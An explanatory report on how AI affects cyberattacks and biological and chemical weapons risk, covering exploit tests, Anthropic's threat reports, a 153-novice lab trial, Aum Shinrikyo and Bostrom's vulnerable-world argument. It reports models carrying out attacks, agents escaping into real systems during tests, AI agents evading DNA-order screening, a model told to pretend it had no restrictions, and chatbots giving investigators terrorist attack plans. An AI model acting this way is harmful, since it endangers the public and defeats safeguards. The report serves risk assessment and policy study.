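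Dream Research found signs that the attackers had used AI to make some of their tools, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack itself. Hacktron, a security company, tested whether models could adapt an existing PHP2Shell attack to a new target. Frontier models succeeded within hours, but the open models Hacktron tested failed. If that test is representative, the people behind the firewall attacks probably had a frontier model, considerable skill of their own, or both. Hacktron expects open models to catch up. One open model, GLM-5.3, had already built attacks on Firefox from published fixes, so success depends heavily on the flaw.

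Some of the other attacks can be explained without AI. One day after a researcher publicly described flaws in Plex, criminals began attacking servers that hadn't installed the fix, which Plex had released more than two months earlier. The one attempt to exploit Brotli that researchers have documented in detail failed all 50 times they replayed it.

The label also makes the month's attacks look more sudden than they were. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* notes that forum users included under it a case in which attackers had tampered with a backup program's update servers between April and July.

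It is still unknown how the early attacker got the details of PHP2Shell, which models the firewall attackers used, and how many break-ins have not yet been noticed. None of the findings links the month's attacks to an open-weight model or to people with little skill.

### How common are autonomous attacks?

Some of the AI that criminals buy is fake. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University in St Petersburg studied services that sell "unrestricted" AI for hacking at $60 to $700, and examined the leaked source code of one of them. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that the service used an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral to summarise public articles on cybersecurity. The sellers had told the model to pretend it had no restrictions. The advertised tools for scanning networks and making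 self-changing viruses did not exist. About 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

Those customers probably got no more help than a search engine would have given them. The fraud also suggests that some would-be hackers can't recognise a capable model or set up a free one. But this was a single service, and the fraud doesn't show that the better open models are any less capable. According to the same study, open models match closed ones on cyber tasks after 5 to 13 months, which makes it easier for new attackers to start.

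The researchers also analysed 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks. AI acted autonomously or nearly autonomously in only five of them (9%). Those five include a legal search for flaws and tests in which agents escaped into real systems, so malicious attackers ran at most three. In the other 50, people used AI as an assistant, for example to write malicious code or work through stolen data.

Anthropic's reports give a very different impression, because Claude carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the operations in the September 2026 report. The two findings are compatible. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which it states "aren't typical misuse", so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen.

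Anthropic also has a larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% over a year, according to *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* (Raj, 2026). Attackers may have become more ambitious, or Anthropic may have become better at catching the ambitious ones. The sample leaves out banned accounts whose activity Anthropic could not assess in detail, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. An elaborate attack produces more records than a single suspicious question, so leaving out these accounts probably makes the average attacker look more dangerous.

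Other biases work in the opposite direction. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* argues that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do. These attackers are better at avoiding detection and may prefer a downloaded model that no developer can monitor. Anthropic also sees only how Claude is used. It reasonably believes that other frontier models show the same patterns, but it can't confirm this from its own records.

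Security companies see more of what happens to victims, but they sell protection and usually can't tell which model an attacker used. CrowdStrike reports that activity by attackers using AI rose 89% in 2025. Some of that rise could come from attackers who only started using a chatbot to polish their emails.

As a result, there is the least evidence about the open-weight models that matter most to the outsider claim. Attackers' use of these models becomes known mainly through their mistakes, such as sending instructions to a decoy. A controlled trial would measure more directly how much the models help beginners. Researchers could ask beginners to break into a practice network, let half of them use an open-weight model, and compare the two groups.

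### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic argued that it should keep releasing capable models because the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence. Its investigators used Claude to analyse data from that campaign. PHP2Shell supports the argument, since defenders with AI found the flaws at least two months before the first known attack. Cloudflare also had filters in place about nine hours before the public announcement, and gave them to non-paying customers.

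Defenders may gain more over time if AI finds old flaws faster than programmers create new ones. One security expert told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". AI could also make it easier to prove mathematically that a program meets its requirements. Anthropic said in October that it had checked more than 100 software libraries this way and found errors that trillions of test runs had missed. Sundararajan points out that such a proof is only as good as the description of what the program should do, and people still have to check that description.

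In the short term, though, many users were slow to install the PHP fix. The number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. By 28 October, the Dutch cybersecurity agency had confirmed that 218 products were vulnerable and 144 were fixed, and it was still investigating 354. Even the experts behind the Alpine Linux operating system made mistakes when they tried to repair an earlier flaw in GitLab. They installed the wrong version, then found that the right one did not protect their particular setup.

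Much of this work falls on people with little money or time. Volunteers wrote many of the PHP repairs, and the early leak meant they had to race attackers. The British government took down 32 online services, largely as a precaution, so the flaw disrupted public services even where nobody had exploited it. Lambert takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, which may be true for a few weeks, but teams can't keep up that pace for years.

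AI can also weaken malware detection, which used to slow attackers down because they had to change their malware each time a security company learned to recognise it. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders could look for suspicious behaviour instead of known files. Behaviour is harder to disguise, but looking for it is also more likely to raise false alarms.

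The risk to ordinary victims depends partly on what an attack costs. Anthropic argues that AI makes attacks cheaper while leaving the possible gains about the same. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 10% chance of bringing in $20,000, and so is worth $2,000 on average. If it takes $5,000 of skilled labour, a criminal seeking profit will leave the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, each attempt earns an average profit of $1,500. Defences that halved the chance of success would still leave an average profit of $500, and the firm would have to get the chance below 2.5% before attacks lost money on average. These figures are invented, but they show how a small firm could become worth attacking even if its defences get no worse.

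Large companies can buy AI tools and hire people to act on the results. Sundararajan worries that AI firms could profit from both sides, and compares them to private firefighters in ancient Rome who bargained with the owners of burning buildings. She sees a hint of this in an appeal by Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, although he urged security teams to ask their boards for help "not for ai, for the basics". He expected the difficult period to last about 18 months. Small firms have no security team to make such a request, so they gain most from protection that needs no staff, such as updates that install themselves and filters that internet providers run for everyone.

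## Biological and chemical weapons: what a small group could do with AI

Hackers do nearly all their work at a keyboard, so a model can take over much of it. People who want to make a biological or chemical weapon also have to obtain materials, handle them in a laboratory and spread what they make. A chatbot can only advise on those steps, and how much that helps depends on what has stopped such people until now. Much of the evidence on that comes from a Japanese cult that did not have AI.

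### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio in Tokyo in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should bring it about. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties and millions of dollars for weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues conducted with leading members, some of them on death row, for their report *Aum Shinrikyo* (second edition, 2012).

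The cult turned to biological weapons in 1990, after a humiliating defeat in a parliamentary election. It tried to make botulinum toxin and sprayed large amounts of liquid from trucks near government buildings and American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. In 1993 it released anthrax in Tokyo, again without harming anyone. Even members who accidentally inhaled the material reported no ill effects.

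The cult was much more successful with sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to kill people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. The Tokyo attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

The biological programme failed partly through lack of knowledge. Its head had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, but he wasn't a microbiologist. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either organism.

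Another problem was that he had little practical experience of working with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, as saying that "you need to have a hands-on feel" for growing them. Danzig thought a trained chemist could make a chemical weapon by more or less following a recipe.

The cult was also badly organised. It sprayed its supposed toxin even after tests on mice had shown no effect. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, the others feared a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. Asahara seems to have decided on a whim when work restarted. Members also avoided ordinary suppliers for fear that the police would trace their purchases.

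A modern chatbot could have helped the cult most by supplying the knowledge it lacked, but it could not have given anyone practice, and leaders who ignored their own test results might have ignored a chatbot too. Bleek judges that any one of several obstacles would have been enough to stop the cult, so removing one would probably not have produced a working biological weapon. But he warns against generalising from such a strange group, since a better-run one might avoid many of its mistakes. The sarin attacks show that a private group could kill with a chemical weapon thirty years ago, using only its own chemists.

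### A trial with 153 novices

To test whether a model makes up for missing knowledge and skill, researchers can give people harmless versions of the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

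The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate programs that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training in safety and in using language models, but none in biology, and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

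The trial's main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung this result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

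The results for smaller steps are more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models reached the step.

Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimate that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

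If 20% of novices can do a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 28% could do it with a language model, but the interval runs from about 15% to 52%. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make novices five times as successful at a typical task, but poor evidence on whether the models doubled novices' success or made no difference.

The tasks also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or link the tasks into one continuous process. But they had only eight weeks, whereas Aum kept trying for years.

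### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

The trial's implications for newer models depend on why the novices failed. If the models gave them bad advice that caused the failures, more accurate models could help a lot, but better advice would help less if the novices failed because they lacked a trained biologist's hands-on skills.

There is evidence for both explanations. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The non-profit SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice. They concluded that missing hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. But both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any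 single language model or other resource, which makes sense if they needed to see how somebody does the work.

Novices may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, although people who uploaded more pictures did no better at cell culture. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, shows a similar gap. Leading experts averaged 22% and novices with language models scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. A person who doesn't know which answer to trust can miss many of a model's correct answers, although some of the gap may come from novices using older models.

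By the end of 2026 the models in the trial were well over a year old, and most participants' work came before GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Researchers will struggle to keep up with new models because such trials take so long to prepare. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) explains that this trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year, and that skilled organisers were harder to find than money.

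*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later trial, in November 2026, that involved no laboratory work. Novices spent five hours writing a plan to recreate a dangerous virus, some with help from a new model called Beam and the others with Kimi K3. The trial produced no statistically significant result, and the report concludes that neither model "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". That conclusion is too strong, because the trial was very small and could easily have missed a real difference. Every participant also used one of the two models, so the trial can't show whether either was better than an ordinary internet search.

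### What developers and institutes report

The case for worrying about newer models comes mainly from work done on computers. In a study of eight sets of such tasks, published the same month as the laboratory trial, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers from the two studies that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that the multiple sounds larger than the actual change in accuracy, from about 5% to about 17%, and novices with a model still got most answers wrong.

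Models can also do some of this work themselves, instead of helping a novice do it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology with software, including one on getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent did better than the median human expert on all three. The agents were weaker where a task called for new reasoning instead of published methods. None of the tasks required physical lab work, although one involved writing code for laboratory robots. As such robots spread, a person's lack of manual lab skill may matter less.

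Results like these led OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to strengthen their safeguards in 2025. They had no proof that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons, but they could no longer rule it out. That December, AISI reported that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria.

Anthropic separates known weapons from novel ones. A model that helps with a known weapon replaces some of the training and advice that a state programme would have. To help with a novel weapon, a model would have to contribute to a discovery, and the result could be worse because nobody would have prepared for it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the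 company's threshold for novel weapons.

Since Anthropic's revision in May, a model meets that threshold only if it can replace a leading specialist, so a model that has not crossed it could still give a great deal of help. The finding is also about well-resourced groups, while the laboratory trial studied people with no experience and no team.

Specialised models may matter more than chatbots for creating new biological designs. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses don't infect people, and expert teams made them, but the work shows that AI can already contribute to new designs.

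Some critics think researchers have tested the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that helping experts matters more than helping novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests a middle group of people with basic university training, who can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Aum's head of biology had more training than that, though in a neighbouring field, so he is closer to the people these critics have in mind than the undergraduates in the trial were.

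### When a tiny fraction is enough

All these findings concern how much AI helps one person or one team. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if almost everyone had a destructive ability. He argues that technology could reach a level at which the devastation of civilisation becomes almost certain by default. In one of his examples, do-it-yourself biology tools let anybody with basic training kill millions of people.

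By "default" he means a world like today's, in which the police can't reliably prevent such acts, there is no effective global government, and people have very diverse motives. In a large enough population, a few people will want to cause mass destruction. There may be none among a few thousand specialists able to do it, but there will almost certainly be at least one once millions are able.

Let *N* be the number of people able to attempt an attack, *w* the fraction of them who try each year and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks a year is *Nwp*. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *t* years is 1 − exp(−*Nwpt*). The table uses invented values of one in a million for *w* and 1% for *p*.

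| People able to try | Attempts per year | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.05% |
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 50 million | 50 | 99% |

The people in the last row are no more hateful or competent than those in the first. Halving the success rate in the last row would still leave a 92% chance of a successful attack within ten years. To bring the chance back down to 5%, the fraction of people who try would have to fall to one in a hundred million.

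GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a more careful estimate, based on historical cases and expert judgement. It assumes that AI lets a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, or from about 1.5% to 9.6% over ten years. GovAI estimates 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

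The novice trial found no significant difference, but it doesn't rule out an effect close to GovAI's assumption, which GovAI would consider very serious. In Hong and colleagues' later analysis, participants with a model were 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks as those with only the internet, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded with only the internet, the top of that interval would mean about 15.5% with a model, a gain of nine percentage points. That is an extreme reading of the data, and completing separate tasks with harmless material is much easier than making a dangerous pathogen.

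Better laboratory results needn't raise the danger in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful, forecasters would put the chance of a human-caused outbreak only twice as high.

### Objections to the argument

The calculation treats ability and willingness as independent, but they probably aren't. Someone who spends ten years becoming a virologist usually acquires colleagues, a career and a reason to want the world to continue. Long training therefore filters out some dangerous people. This makes today's world safer than the calculation suggests, but it also supports Bostrom's worry, because an AI model that replaced the training would remove that filter.

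People who want to kill may also prefer other methods. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* argues that terrorists have historically favoured cheap, reliable and adaptable tools over sophisticated ones. Aum fits this only partly, since it persisted with biology for years before it had any success with chemicals. Past warnings have also proved exaggerated. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* reports that terrorists produced only fairly crude weapons of this kind in the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but warns that AI and synthetic biology may have changed the situation.

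The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or hacking. Some figures now suggest such a trend. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a count of drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. But the count doesn't measure deaths, cartels are large and rich, and the skill spread from person to person without AI.

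Bostrom argues that if the world were vulnerable, stabilising it would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance, which in practice would mean watching very large numbers of people. He doesn't claim that the world is already vulnerable. Hanson replies that extreme cases are a bad basis for general rules.

Even a very accurate monitoring system would also flag far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose a government monitors the 50 million people in the last row of the table. Its system catches 99% of the 50 who attempt an attack each year and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 50,000 innocent people, and only about one suspect in a thousand would be guilty. The system would still cut the ten-year chance of a successful attack from 99% to 5%. But a real system would probably be much less accurate, and a government could turn it against its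 opponents. People who resented it might also become more willing to attack.

Governments can monitor materials instead of people. An attacker may need to order synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts have cautiously praised the rules the United States introduced for such orders in autumn 2026. Aum's fear of buying from ordinary suppliers suggests that traceable purchases deter some people. The *ABC-Bench* results indicate that suppliers will need to keep improving their checks as AI agents get better at evading them. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab works partly on keeping AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

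### Predictions that could fail

Arguments about rare disasters are hard to settle because a decade without one fits almost any theory. So *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors (Belfer Center, October 2026), ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack by cyber, biological or chemical means might happen.

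Casper explained some of their thinking in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He counts an attack as major if over 50 people die or are badly hurt, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The table below pairs his expectations with evidence that would count against them.

| What Casper expects | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A very large attack will probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one | The attackers used a closed model with strong safeguards |
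| Risks are credible within months or a year or two, if not now | Capable models spread widely for years, but attempts keep failing |
| An open-weight model might match Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking by about Christmas 2026 | Tests in early 2027 still find a clear gap |
| Something will happen eventually | Nothing, because there is no deadline |

The prediction about safeguards is the most useful for policy. If it is right, further improving the best-protected models would do little to prevent the first major attack, and governments should concentrate on open-weight models and careless developers. But "poorly safeguarded" needs to be defined in advance. Otherwise, after an attack, people could call almost any model that helped the attackers poorly safeguarded, and the prediction could never be proved wrong.

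Casper thinks a developer that uses every available safeguard can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse. On 18 November the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid (Homeland Security Newswire, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Either these four services did not use every available safeguard, or the safeguards work less well than Casper believes. The article names no biological attacks, so the finding is weaker evidence about biological weapons.

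The same article draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and learn to arm drones. No case amounted to the kind of mass-casualty attack that AI companies warn about. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that this pattern will continue and calls the likely effect "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The interviews show that an armed group found the models worth using, but not how well it would have done without them.

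Judging the predictions will be harder if the first case is chemical. Aum's attack in Tokyo would probably meet the definition of a major event, except that it didn't involve AI. If a group repeated it after consulting a chatbot, newspapers might call it the first AI-enabled attack of its kind, even if the group's chemists could have managed alone. Investigators would have to learn which steps the group had failed at before it asked for help. If the group used a hosted model, the developer's records might show this. If it used a downloaded one, investigators would depend on whatever the attackers had left on their own computers.
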